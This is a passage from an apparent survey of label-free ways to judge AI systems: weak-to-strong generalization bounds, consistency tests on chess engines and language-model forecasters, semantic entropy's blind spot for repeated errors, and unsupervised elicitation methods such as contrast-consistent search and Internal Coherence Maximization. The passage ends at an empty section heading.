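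If the flow was not steady and the true depths were 1, 6 and 5, the reports, the student's line and the misfit would be the same, but the supervisor would be perfect and the student would be worse by 2. The certificate therefore depends on the assumption that the true depths lie on a straight line.

### How well misfit predicts the gain

Charikar and colleagues proved a version for a truth that lies slightly outside the student's set. If the best student in the set has an average squared error of ε, the guarantee weakens by an amount of order √ε, plus terms that shrink as the training sample grows. For small errors, √ε is much larger than ε. For example, when ε is 0.01, √ε is 0.1. Calculating ε requires information about the truth.

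In their simulations with small neural networks, the gain was almost equal to the misfit. They also trained a chemistry model on the answers of eight much smaller ones, and tested a rule that chooses the resulting student for which the supervisor's error minus the misfit is smallest. This rule needs labels to measure the supervisor's error. On two of three datasets it picked the best student. On the third it chose one with a squared error of 5.0 when another had 3.8. On a solubility dataset, the misfit exceeded the supervisor's error by 0.89 for the chosen pair. The exact form of the theorem would then imply that the student's squared error was negative, which is impossible, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions must have failed.

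When the networks exchanged roles, so that the one with the better representation supervised the one with the worse, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy instead of its gain. Cutting the pretraining data to five tasks of 250 examples each produced a similar pattern without an exchange, because the larger network then learned a worse representation than the smaller one. It is therefore not safe to assume from model size that the student can represent the truth. A developer who measured only the misfit could not tell a gain from a loss.

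Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the theorem to any error measure that is a Bregman divergence, the family that Predd and colleagues used for forecasts. This brings in classification, where developers usually measure error by cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as a model gives the right answer less probability. The extension changes the usual training in two ways:

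- Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, from the student's outputs to the supervisor's. Standard training uses the opposite direction.
- The student's output is a weighted average of *k* classification layers, because the functions that one such layer can produce do not form a convex set. The guarantee falls short by an error term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*k*.

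They tried this with *k* = 100 on four language tasks, with the smallest GPT-2 model supervising three larger ones, and on two image tasks. On the language tasks, every student had a lower test loss than its supervisor, and students with more misfit had lower losses. But the gain was consistently smaller than the misfit, although the theorem suggests it should be at least as large, apart from the error term. An important cause was that realizability failed, because even students trained on correct labels made substantial errors. When Mulgund and Pabbaraju measured error against the predictions of the best such student instead of the truth, the gain matched the misfit much more closely.

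This suggests that the training brought the students closer to the best student of their kind, which is progress towards the truth only to the extent that the best student is accurate. The theorem guarantees a lower loss but not a higher accuracy, though the two usually improved together in the paper's experiments.

### Averaging over supervisors instead

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) requires neither convexity nor realizability, the assumption that the student can represent the truth. It compares errors averaged over the supervisors that different training data could have produced. Its bound is again the supervisor's error minus the misfit, plus a remainder. For squared error, the remainder is a product of the student's distance from the truth and its distance from the average of the supervisors that could have led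 to it. If the second distance is zero, the remainder is zero whatever the truth is.

Suppose three equally likely supervisors would answer a question with 4, 6 and 8, and training on any of them yields a student that answers 6. If the truth is *f*, the student's squared error is (6 − *f*)², while the supervisors' average squared error is (6 − *f*)² + 8/3. The student's error is therefore lower by 8/3 whatever *f* is, and 8/3 is the average misfit, the squared difference between student and supervisor. But this certifies the student only against the supervisors' average error. If the truth is 8, the third supervisor has zero error, while the student trained on it has a squared error of 4.

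The assumption here is about how supervisors vary rather than about the truth. Xu and colleagues note that developers generally cannot compute the average supervisor, but they prove that a large enough student approaches it in one form of linear regression. Averaging removes only the errors that differ between supervisors, so the student inherits any mistake they all make.

### Identical observations, opposite results

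*Accuracy Is Not Value*, by Li and Cai, isolates exactly what is missing when the truth may lie outside the student's set. Subtracting the student's squared error from the supervisor's cancels the *f*² terms, so the gain *G* is

$$G = \mathbb{E}w^2 - \mathbb{E}s^2 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[f(w-s)]$$

The first two terms depend only on the supervisor's and student's answers. The third depends on how the truth aligns with the differences between those answers. If the student is the supervisor's projection onto a set of linear functions, the first two terms together equal the misfit. Realizability makes the third term zero, so the gain equals the misfit. Without realizability, the third term can be positive or negative.

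*Accuracy Is Not Value* gives a small example. Three fair coin flips, *u*, *z* and *v*, describe each question, and each is worth +1 or −1. The supervisor answers 2*u* + *z* + *v*. The student can represent *u* and *z* but not *v*, so training on the supervisor's answers makes it answer 2*u* + *z*. The misfit is 1. The true answer is *u*/2 + *v* in one world and the exact negative of that in the other:

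| True answer | Supervisor's squared error | Student's squared error | Student's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u*/2 + *v* | 3.25 | 4.25 | −1 |
| −*u*/2 − *v* | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3 |

Training removed *v* from the supervisor's answers. This hurts in the first world, where *v* belongs in the answer, and helps in the second, where the supervisor had the sign of *v* wrong. The questions, the supervisor's answers and the student's answers are identical in both worlds. Any method without labels will therefore get the sign of the gain wrong at least half the time in one of them, however much unlabelled data it has. If the true answer were *u*/2 or −*u*/2, with no *v*, realizability would hold and the student would gain 1 in both.

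Knowing how the supervisor was trained can narrow the possibilities, because its answers then carry information about the truth, but this may not be enough to tell whether the student is better. In another of the paper's examples, the supervisor is known to be the best fit to the true answers among the functions it can represent. The same observations are still consistent with one world where the student gains 1/6 and another where it loses 5/2.

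A weaker assumption than realizability can sometimes settle the sign. Let *M* be the misfit and *A* the squared error that the student would have if it had trained on correct labels. For a student that projects onto a set of linear functions, the paper's results imply that

$$M - 2\sqrt{AM} \;\leq\; G \;\leq\; M + 2\sqrt{AM}$$

The student is therefore certain to be better if the misfit is more than four times *A*. In the coin example, *M* and *A* are both 1, so the gain can be anywhere from −1 to 3. It is −1 in one of the two worlds and 3 in the other. An observer who knew that *A* was below 0.25 could certify the student. Unlabelled answers cannot provide such a bound, but experience with similar labelled tasks might.

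### How many labels would settle the sign

A modest number of labels can replace the assumption, because the unknown term is a single average, $\mathbb{E}[f(w-s)]$. An observer can estimate it by labelling randomly chosen questions, multiplying each label by the supervisor's answer minus the student's, and averaging the results. Questions on which the two agree contribute zero to this average.

The number of labels needed depends on how noisy the labels are and how far the gain is from zero. For a fixed size of disagreement between supervisor and student, it is of order

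$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma^2}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the labels, γ is the size of the gain or loss and δ is the accepted chance of getting its sign wrong. Suppose the misfit is 1, σ is 1 and the observer knows that the gain is either +0.5 or −0.5. In the paper's simplest model, 44 labels are then enough to get the sign right with 95% probability. If the gain is +0.25 or −0.25, it takes 174. Halving the gain roughly quadruples the cost, but a smaller gain also makes a wrong choice less harmful.

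The formula does not depend on the student's parameter count, and testing several supervisors at once need not require many more labels. In simulations that allowed a 10% chance of getting any sign wrong, the number of labels needed stayed between about 100 and 110 as the number of supervisors grew from 2 to 256, when their students all dropped the same component of the answer. When each student dropped a different, unrelated component, the number of labels rose from 175 to 749.

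Labels from other tasks may also help, if those tasks resemble the new one. In *After the Federation*, Zhao (2026) considers a hospital or device that arrives after a group of organisations has finished training models together, and must decide whether to adopt one of their models or keep its own. Zhao proves that unlabelled data cannot guarantee both that switching will do no harm and that it will bring a positive gain, because the same observations fit opposite labels. Earlier participants who do have labels can be used to certify the average gain statistically, assuming the newcomer comes from the same population. With five candidate models, certifying an average gain of 20 percentage points at 95% confidence takes at least 231 such participants. In simulations with 384, the rule approved a switch 99.8% of the time when the newcomers' average gain was 20 points. It approved the switch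 just as often when the newcomers' average gain was 25 points lower, so that switching did harm on average.

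## Consistency tests on AI systems and how closely they track accuracy

A tester can look for contradictions among a system's answers without labels or an assumption about the truth. Software engineers have long tested programs this way. Someone who writes a program to compute sines may not know the sine of 0.7312 to ten decimal places, but does know that sin(*x*) and sin(π − *x*) are equal. If the program returns clearly different values for the two inputs, it has a bug. Chen, Cheung and Yiu described this approach, called *metamorphic testing*, in a 1998 technical report.

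Fluri and colleagues applied it to questions whose answers nobody knows. In symbols, each of their rules pairs a condition *P* on the inputs with a condition *Q* on the correct outputs, and a model *f* is consistent with the rule if, for all inputs,

$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots) \;\Rightarrow\; Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \dots)$$

For sines, *P* is "the second input is π minus the first" and *Q* is "the two outputs are equal". One violation proves an error, but proving that a model has none is hard for most rules because the proof must cover every possible input.

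### Chess engines that contradict themselves

Chess engines are a useful test case because they are already far stronger than any human. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that evaluates a position with a number between −1 (the player to move will lose) and 1 (the player will win). They used four rules:

- **Forced moves.** If a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot change the expected result.
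- **Recommended moves.** Playing the engine's own preferred move should barely change its evaluation, which already assumes the best play.
- **Mirroring.** Giving White's position to Black and Black's to White produces an equivalent position.
- **Board transformations.** Without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference.

They checked the first three rules on 400,000 positions from a database of games. For the fourth, they generated 200,000 random positions without pawns, applied seven rotations and reflections to each, and recorded the largest difference in evaluation.

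| Rule | Difference above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Mirroring | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare but serious. If two equivalent positions receive evaluations 0.5 apart, at least one is off by 0.25 or more, by the same reasoning that gives a minimum error for paraphrases. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After Black made the move, Leela's estimate fell to 0% because the move let White force checkmate.

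Random sampling also missed many of the worst cases. Fluri and colleagues replaced it with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies the positions that produce the largest contradictions. In its first run, 0.09% of positions had differences above 0.75, nine times the rate in random sampling. It found fewer small differences than random sampling because it was searching for large ones. The number of violations found therefore depends on the search method as well as the engine.

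Leela plays better with more computation, and it also became more consistent. When it examined eight times as many continuations per position, its failures fell by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. This link between strength and consistency did not extend reliably to engines of different designs. Stockfish, another superhuman engine, also broke all four rules, and Fluri and colleagues concluded that consistency does not necessarily correlate with standard measures of performance.

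These engines are clearly better than humans at chess, because they beat humans in actual games. The violations prove that the engines make mistakes, but they are not evidence against the engines' superiority. Having no violations would not establish superiority either, since a program that evaluated every position as a draw would obey all four rules and still be useless as a player.

### Forecasts and legal judgments

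No tournament result is available for forecasts about the 2030s. Fluri and colleagues put 380 such questions, in 1,220 variants, to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which were then OpenAI's current models. Besides negations and paraphrases, they tested two other kinds of rule. Some quantities can only move in one direction, such as the number of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest. Conditional probabilities must also obey Bayes' rule, which requires that

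$$P(A \text{ given } B)\,P(B) = P(B \text{ given } A)\,P(A)$$

They scored violations from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong. The last column of the table gives results for when they prompted GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first and answer the two together.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with negation prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
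| One-directional change | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

Randomness in the models' answers accounted for less than a fifth of the strong paraphrase violations. GPT-4 was more consistent than its predecessor, but it improved much less on Bayes' rule than on the simpler rules. The negation prompt nearly eliminated strong violations of the rule it targeted but did not make GPT-4 more consistent on the other two rules. A developer who makes a model pass one check therefore cannot assume it will pass others.

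The legal tests used cases in which people may disagree about the right decision but can agree that some pairs of decisions make no sense. GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then decided again after the researchers made each suspect's criminal record better or worse. For 78 suspects (5%), the model refused bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one. Fluri and colleagues suggest that violations were less common here because each record contained only a few facts, which makes a simple rule easy to apply. A simple rule can be consistent but unjust, since a judge who refuses bail to everyone would pass this test.

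The researchers' other legal model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its prediction, but rewording the fact the model weighted most heavily flipped half of its "no violation" predictions. As in chess, a targeted search found inconsistencies that random tests had mostly missed.

### Measuring inconsistency as a trader's profit

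A single consistency violation cannot show which of two models is more accurate. But if the more consistent model is usually the more accurate one, an observer could use consistency to guess whether the student or the supervisor is more accurate. Measuring the correlation between consistency and accuracy requires labels for earlier models and questions, and the guess is justified only if the new models and questions resemble the earlier ones.

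In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) looked for a correlation between consistency and accuracy. To add up violations of different rules, they measured each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. The forecaster's probabilities serve as prices, and the trader may move any price. Moving the price of an event from *q* to *p* earns the trader log(*p*/*q*) if the event happens and log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)) if it does not. Either amount may be negative.

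Suppose the forecaster gives an event probability *a* and its negation probability *b*. The trader moves the prices to *p* and 1 − *p*, choosing *p* so that the profit is the same whether or not the event happens. That profit is

$$-2\log\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)b}\right)$$

The trader's profit is zero when *a* and *b* add up to 1. If they are 0.5 and 0.6, the trader moves the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55 and makes about 0.01. Paleka and colleagues counted any profit of 0.01 or more as a failed check. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 also differs from 1 by 0.1, but the profit is about 0.057, because a logarithmic score penalizes errors near 0 and 1 more heavily.

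This measure is closely related to the theorem about repairing contradictory forecasts. The trader's prices are a repaired, consistent forecast, and the guaranteed profit is the minimum amount by which this forecast's total logarithmic score beats the original prices' score.

### Which checks track forecasting error

Paleka and colleagues ran ten checks on forecasters built from eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several sizes of Llama 3.1, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They used one set of questions from forecasting websites and another from news articles. The outcomes of all the questions were known, so the researchers could also compute each forecaster's Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the outcomes (1 or 0).

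The table gives the correlation between inconsistency, measured by the trader's profit, and the Brier score. A positive number means forecasters with more violations tended to have larger errors. The last column gives the result for a forecaster that answers 50% to every question.

| Check | Rule | Website questions | News questions | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | passes |
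| Paraphrase | Same event, same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 | passes |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 | passes |
| And–or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | passes |
| And | P(A and B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 | passes |
| Or | P(A or B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 | passes |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | fails |
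| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | fails |
| Double conditional | The same with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | fails |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by P(B) and P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 | passes |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

The correlations between consistency and accuracy range from 0.92 to −0.36. On the news questions, forecasters that obeyed the negation rule better were, if anything, slightly less accurate. If this pattern held for a student and its supervisor, choosing between them by this check would be worse than choosing at random.

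Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster can pass the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks by always answering 50%. The formulas show that this forecaster also passes four others. The three checks it fails have the three highest correlations with forecasting error on the news questions, and two of them have the highest correlations on the website questions. This suggests that checks are more informative when a forecaster cannot pass them with an evasive answer. To pass the conditional checks, a forecaster must give several different probabilities that multiply correctly.

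Even the high correlations need caution. Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters and warn that the pattern may not hold for future ones. They also note that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the correlation. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, also correlated with the Brier score, at 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The combined consistency measure did only slightly better, though unlike the exam it required no labels. (Their second measure of inconsistency, based on statistical hypothesis testing, had combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.)

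Other studies have also found that the relationship depends on the task. Paleka and colleagues cite work by Raj and colleagues (2023) that found little or no correlation between paraphrase consistency and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that test whether models repeat common human misconceptions. *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* (2026) found a strong correlation between accuracy and the agreement of multiple-choice and yes/no answers in models that answer questions about images. It cautions that a biased model's answers may agree and still be wrong.

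*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) examined whether a model becomes more consistent as it becomes more accurate. After training an eight-billion-parameter model to forecast more accurately, the researchers reran Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks. The trader's guaranteed profit fell by 15% overall. Results improved greatly on the "and" and "consequence" checks but got worse on the negation check.

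### Why a more consistent forecaster may be no more accurate

Since a trader's new prices are certain to score better in total than the original ones, a forecaster might improve by adopting them. Paleka and colleagues built a system, ArbitrageForecaster, to try this with GPT-4o-mini. Given a question, it generates a related one, such as the negation, and asks GPT-4o-mini both. It then calculates the trader's prices for the pair and returns the price for the original question. It can also apply the procedure to its own output, which the researchers did up to four times.

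This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks that the system used for its repairs, but it did not reliably make them more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

This result does not contradict the repair theorem, which guarantees a better total score for the whole group of questions. ArbitrageForecaster returns only one answer from the group. Suppose GPT-4o-mini gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6, and the repair changes these to 0.45 and 0.55. The squared errors are:

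| | Original question | Generated negation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens, before repair | 0.2500 | 0.3600 | 0.6100 |
| Event happens, after repair | 0.3025 | 0.3025 | 0.6050 |
| Event does not happen, before repair | 0.2500 | 0.1600 | 0.4100 |
| Event does not happen, after repair | 0.2025 | 0.2025 | 0.4050 |

The total error falls by 0.005 whether or not the event happens. The error on the original question, which is the only one the benchmark scores, rises by 0.0525 if the event happens and falls by 0.0475 if it does not. Over many such questions, the repair reduces that error only if fewer than 47.5% of the events happen. The contradiction is not enough to determine which way the first probability should move.

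Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, compared several repairs on a newer system, GPT-5.1 with web search. For each of 1,587 questions about recent events, they generated about six related ones, including negations, sets of mutually exclusive alternatives and chains of events in which each implies the next. They measured accuracy only on the original questions. The table shows how much each method changed the Brier score and violations of the rules requiring the probabilities of an event and its alternatives to add up to 1.

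| Method | Brier score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent forecast | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask GPT-5.1 to reconcile its forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten forecasts of the same question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Trained reconciler | −9.3% | −86% |
| Trained reconciler, no reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% |

The two methods that removed every violation had the worst accuracy in the table. When GPT-5.1 reconciled its own forecasts, they became less accurate. The theorem does not rule this out, because a model that reconciles its own forecasts may choose any consistent set, not necessarily the nearest one.

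The most accurate method used a smaller language model to revise the forecasts after reading GPT-5.1's reasoning on all the related questions. Yuan and colleagues trained this model on resolved questions, so it learned from labels. Its accuracy was almost unchanged when they trained it without the consistency term. Removing GPT-5.1's reasoning from its input reduced the improvement from 9.3% to 2.7%. The accuracy came mainly from the training and the reasoning, and consistency was a separate benefit.

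### Errors that repetition does not expose

The simplest consistency check is to ask the same question repeatedly. A language model normally chooses each word partly at random, so a model that is guessing may give a different answer each time. *Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, turns this variation into a score. As *OpenHalDet* (2026) describes the calculation, the detector collects several answers and groups together those that imply each other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If group *c* has a share $p_c$ of the total probability, the semantic entropy is

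$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

If 70% of the probability falls on Paris and 30% on Lyon, *H* is about 0.61. If every answer is the same, *H* is zero, whether that answer is Paris or Lyon. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore describes the method as detecting only confabulations, a subset of a model's false statements.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies the errors that this method misses. A model first answers by always choosing the most probable next word, then gives 15 more answers drawn at random. The paper calls the first answer a *self-consistent error* if it is wrong and the other 15 all have the same meaning.

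Among nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied from one attempt to the next on science and trivia questions. The number of self-consistent errors, which repeat across attempts, stayed about the same or rose slightly. As models grow, repeating a question therefore exposes a smaller share of the remaining errors, which is a particular problem for checking a student that is larger than its supervisor.

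Tan and colleagues then measured how well several detectors separated right answers from wrong ones. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer receives a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. Semantic entropy can do worse than guessing because a self-consistent error has almost no entropy by definition, while a model's answers sometimes vary on questions it gets right.

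Classifiers trained on the models' internal activations did better, scoring 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. Training them requires labels. Adding the activations of a second language model that had read the same answer raised the scores to 0.81 to 0.93.

Different models tend to make different self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Comparing the two models' answers would therefore reveal many of these errors as disagreements, but it wouldn't show which model was wrong. A student trained on its supervisor's answers may share more errors with it than two independently developed models share with each other.

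Reasoning before answering has a similar effect to size. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning. Each model is otherwise identical in both modes, so any difference must come from the reasoning. Althoubi drew eight answers to each of 1,171 problems in mathematics, science and other subjects, and calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem would match. Reasoning raised this probability in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger model on one set of mathematics problems.

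Reasoning also made errors less common, as the share of problems that the model got right less than half the time fell from 37% to 14% on average. So a tester who relies on repetition will find fewer errors in a reasoning model, partly because there are fewer and partly because the rest are harder to expose. The tester cannot tell from the amount of variation alone how much each effect contributes.

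### Consistency in the models of 2026

Recent models do well on easy consistency checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested whether forecasts were consistent with simple implications and mutually exclusive outcomes, and most of the models it tested had excellent scores. Harder tests still reveal many contradictions. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, for the probabilities of 14 related events, such as a share price rising by more than a certain amount the next day. They calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per unit staked. One model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to the two halves of a range and 0.8167 to the whole range. A bettor who bought the halves and sold the whole, staking a third of a unit on each, would be certain to gain about 0.011 units.

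The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Every model was inconsistent to some degree, and the newest models were not the most consistent.

Models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.91, which is the best evidence so far that consistency can help rank current models. But the Brier scores were all between 0.197 and 0.216, and only 32 of the 105 pairs of models differed in accuracy by more than sampling error could explain. Some of the models may also have seen the actual share prices in training, which would improve their accuracy scores.

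A model's consistency score also depends on how the tester asks the questions. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B in a single prompt, its contradictions almost disappeared. Adding an irrelevant remark that the user's phone battery was at 70% made the contradictions worse. Comparing a student with its supervisor is therefore meaningful only if both receive the same prompts.

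Asking a model related questions in a single prompt may hide its errors instead of removing them. In *Time as Structure*, Zhyrko, Verberne and Han (2026) asked models six linked questions about each of seven British employment rulings, including the deadline for filing the claim, how many days late it was and whether it was in time. When GPT-5.4 answered each question separately, it contradicted itself on four of the seven rulings. When it answered them all in a single prompt, it never contradicted itself, but its correct verdicts fell from five to four. The open model Gemma 4 also stopped contradicting itself, and its correct verdicts fell from four of six to two of seven. These samples are too small to show that accuracy declined, but they give no sign that it improved.

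Consistency tests can reveal differences between models that an ordinary exam does not. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 logic questions and four reformulations of each, using devices such as double negation. GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini both answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but GPT-5.4 answered all five versions correctly for 86.6% of the questions and GPT-5.4-mini for only 60.3%. OpenAI's older reasoning model o4-mini scored 96.9% on the same measure.

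These scores depend on labels, because Gu and Chen required all five answers to be correct, not just compatible with each other. With its reasoning setting on high, GPT-5.4 wrongly answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions about "all" and "some". Under the benchmark's rules, that answer stays the same when the question is negated. A model that gave it to all five versions would pass a label-free consistency check while getting every version wrong.

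A model can also agree with itself because it makes the same mistake twice. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten leading models produce something to a specification and then judge whether the result met it. A model might rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" is correct, then try to answer it. The more self-consistent models more often reproduced medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, even after allowing for their scores on ordinary benchmarks. With ten models this is only an association, but it is the opposite of the one Andrews and Sarkar found for share prices.

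Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, directly measured how much error consistency checks miss. They described 1,000 small imaginary populations in enough detail to calculate every probability exactly, then asked four systems for those probabilities in several equivalent ways. The gap between a system's two answers to the same question gives a lower bound on its error. This bound accounted for 11% to 52% of the actual error, depending on the system. Both answers shared the rest of the error, so comparing them could not reveal it.

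The checks also ranked the systems differently than accuracy did. A system called Kev had the lowest overall error, and the base version of Qwen3.5-4B had the highest. Yet the sum of Kev's probabilities for an event and its negation differed from 1 by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.12 for the Qwen model. Choosing between the two by this negation check would have meant picking the less accurate system.

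## Training experiments in which consistency is the goal

Developers can train a model to be consistent as well as test whether it is. This training needs no labels, so researchers who have labels can withhold them during training and use them afterwards to measure accuracy. Such experiments directly test how far consistency and correctness can diverge, because they push consistency as high as the training allows.

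### Contrast-consistent search

A language model may repeat a common misconception in its text even when its internal activations contain the information needed to answer correctly. In 2022 Collin Burns, Haotian Ye and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to extract answers from those activations without labels. As Farquhar, Varma and colleagues explain in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), the method turns each yes/no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model reads both, and a small classifier called a probe converts the activations for each text into a probability that the text is true. If the two probabilities are $p_+$ and $p_-$, training adjusts the probe to minimise the sum over all questions of

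$$(p_+ + p_- - 1)^2 + \min(p_+,\, p_-)^2$$

The first term is a negation check, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could make this term zero by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5. The second term is 0.25 for the pair 0.5 and 0.5, 0.01 for 0.9 and 0.1, and zero for 1 and 0.

The proposal relied on the idea that few features other than truth would satisfy this condition. Farquhar and colleagues proved that every yes/no property of the questions can satisfy it perfectly. For example, a probe could give 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities would always add up to 1 and the smaller one would always be 0, so the total loss would be zero, whatever the correct answers are.

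A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Replacing both probabilities for a question with 1 minus their values reverses the probe's answer to it. If the loss treats yes and no alike, this reversal leaves it unchanged, so for any probe and any pattern of answers, another probe with the same loss gives those answers. For the same reason, negation rules can't rank two answer sheets. CCS can't even determine which of its two groups of answers is the true one, and its inventors used labels to decide.

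The theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that they can be simple or that training finds them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested which probes training finds, using Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The probes were accurate on ordinary prompts, but when the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy fell to 50%. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

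In a more realistic version, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Classifiers trained on labels still worked well in these experiments, so the activations contained the right answer, but the consistency condition did not select it.

Even when CCS succeeds, consistency may contribute little. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which activations vary most and ignores consistency, gave answers similar to those from CCS. Farquhar and colleagues cite Scott Emmons's calculation that PCA was 97–98% as effective as CCS in the original experiments.

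### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a second requirement. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for a set of answers that obey simple logical rules and that a pretrained model can also predict from one another. It gives each set of answers the score

$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{ all other questions and their answers}) \;-\; I$$

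Here $y_i$ is the answer assigned to question $x_i$, and $P$ is the probability that the model gives this answer, given the other questions and answers. $I$ is the number of violations, and α sets the balance between the two parts.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
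4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The logical rule requires different labels within each pair, which leaves four of the 16 possible sets of labels. Claims 2 and 4 express the same idea of harmlessness, so the model predicts the same label for both, which leaves two sets. The logical rule allows both of these, so the choice between them depends on what the model learned in pretraining. The model assigns a higher probability to claims 2 and 4 both being true than to both being false, which leaves one set.

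ICM builds its set of answers gradually, because thousands of questions have too many possible sets of answers for any computer to score. It usually starts with eight randomly labeled examples. At each step it picks a question, gives it the answer that the model rates most probable given the other labels, repairs any contradictions and keeps the change if the score rises. Early in the search it also keeps some changes that lower the score, which helps it recover from a bad start. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

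The table compares the accuracy on test questions of Llama 3.1 models trained on ICM's labels with that of models trained on external labels. The CCS figures are for the best layer of activations, which the researchers used labels to identify.

| Task | CCS | ICM | External labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
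| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | not tested | 79.7% | 80.5% |

The external labels were correct answers on every task except the third. There, they were single judgments by crowd workers, and the test answers were majority votes of four people. ICM performed almost as well as training on correct answers and better than training on the crowd workers' judgments.

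The logical rules contributed less than the predictions. Results on TruthfulQA were only moderately worse without the rules. On the third task, however, the search without them almost always ended by giving every question the same label, which makes the labels easy to predict but useless. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability is the main reason for ICM's success.

They also used ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. A stronger model rated it equal on average to an assistant trained on Anthropic's own human labels, with better results on chat and safety and worse ones on maths and code. But on a labelled benchmark, the model trained with ICM to judge replies was less accurate on average than one trained on 5,000 human labels.

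### A 20-point gap that consistency could not reveal

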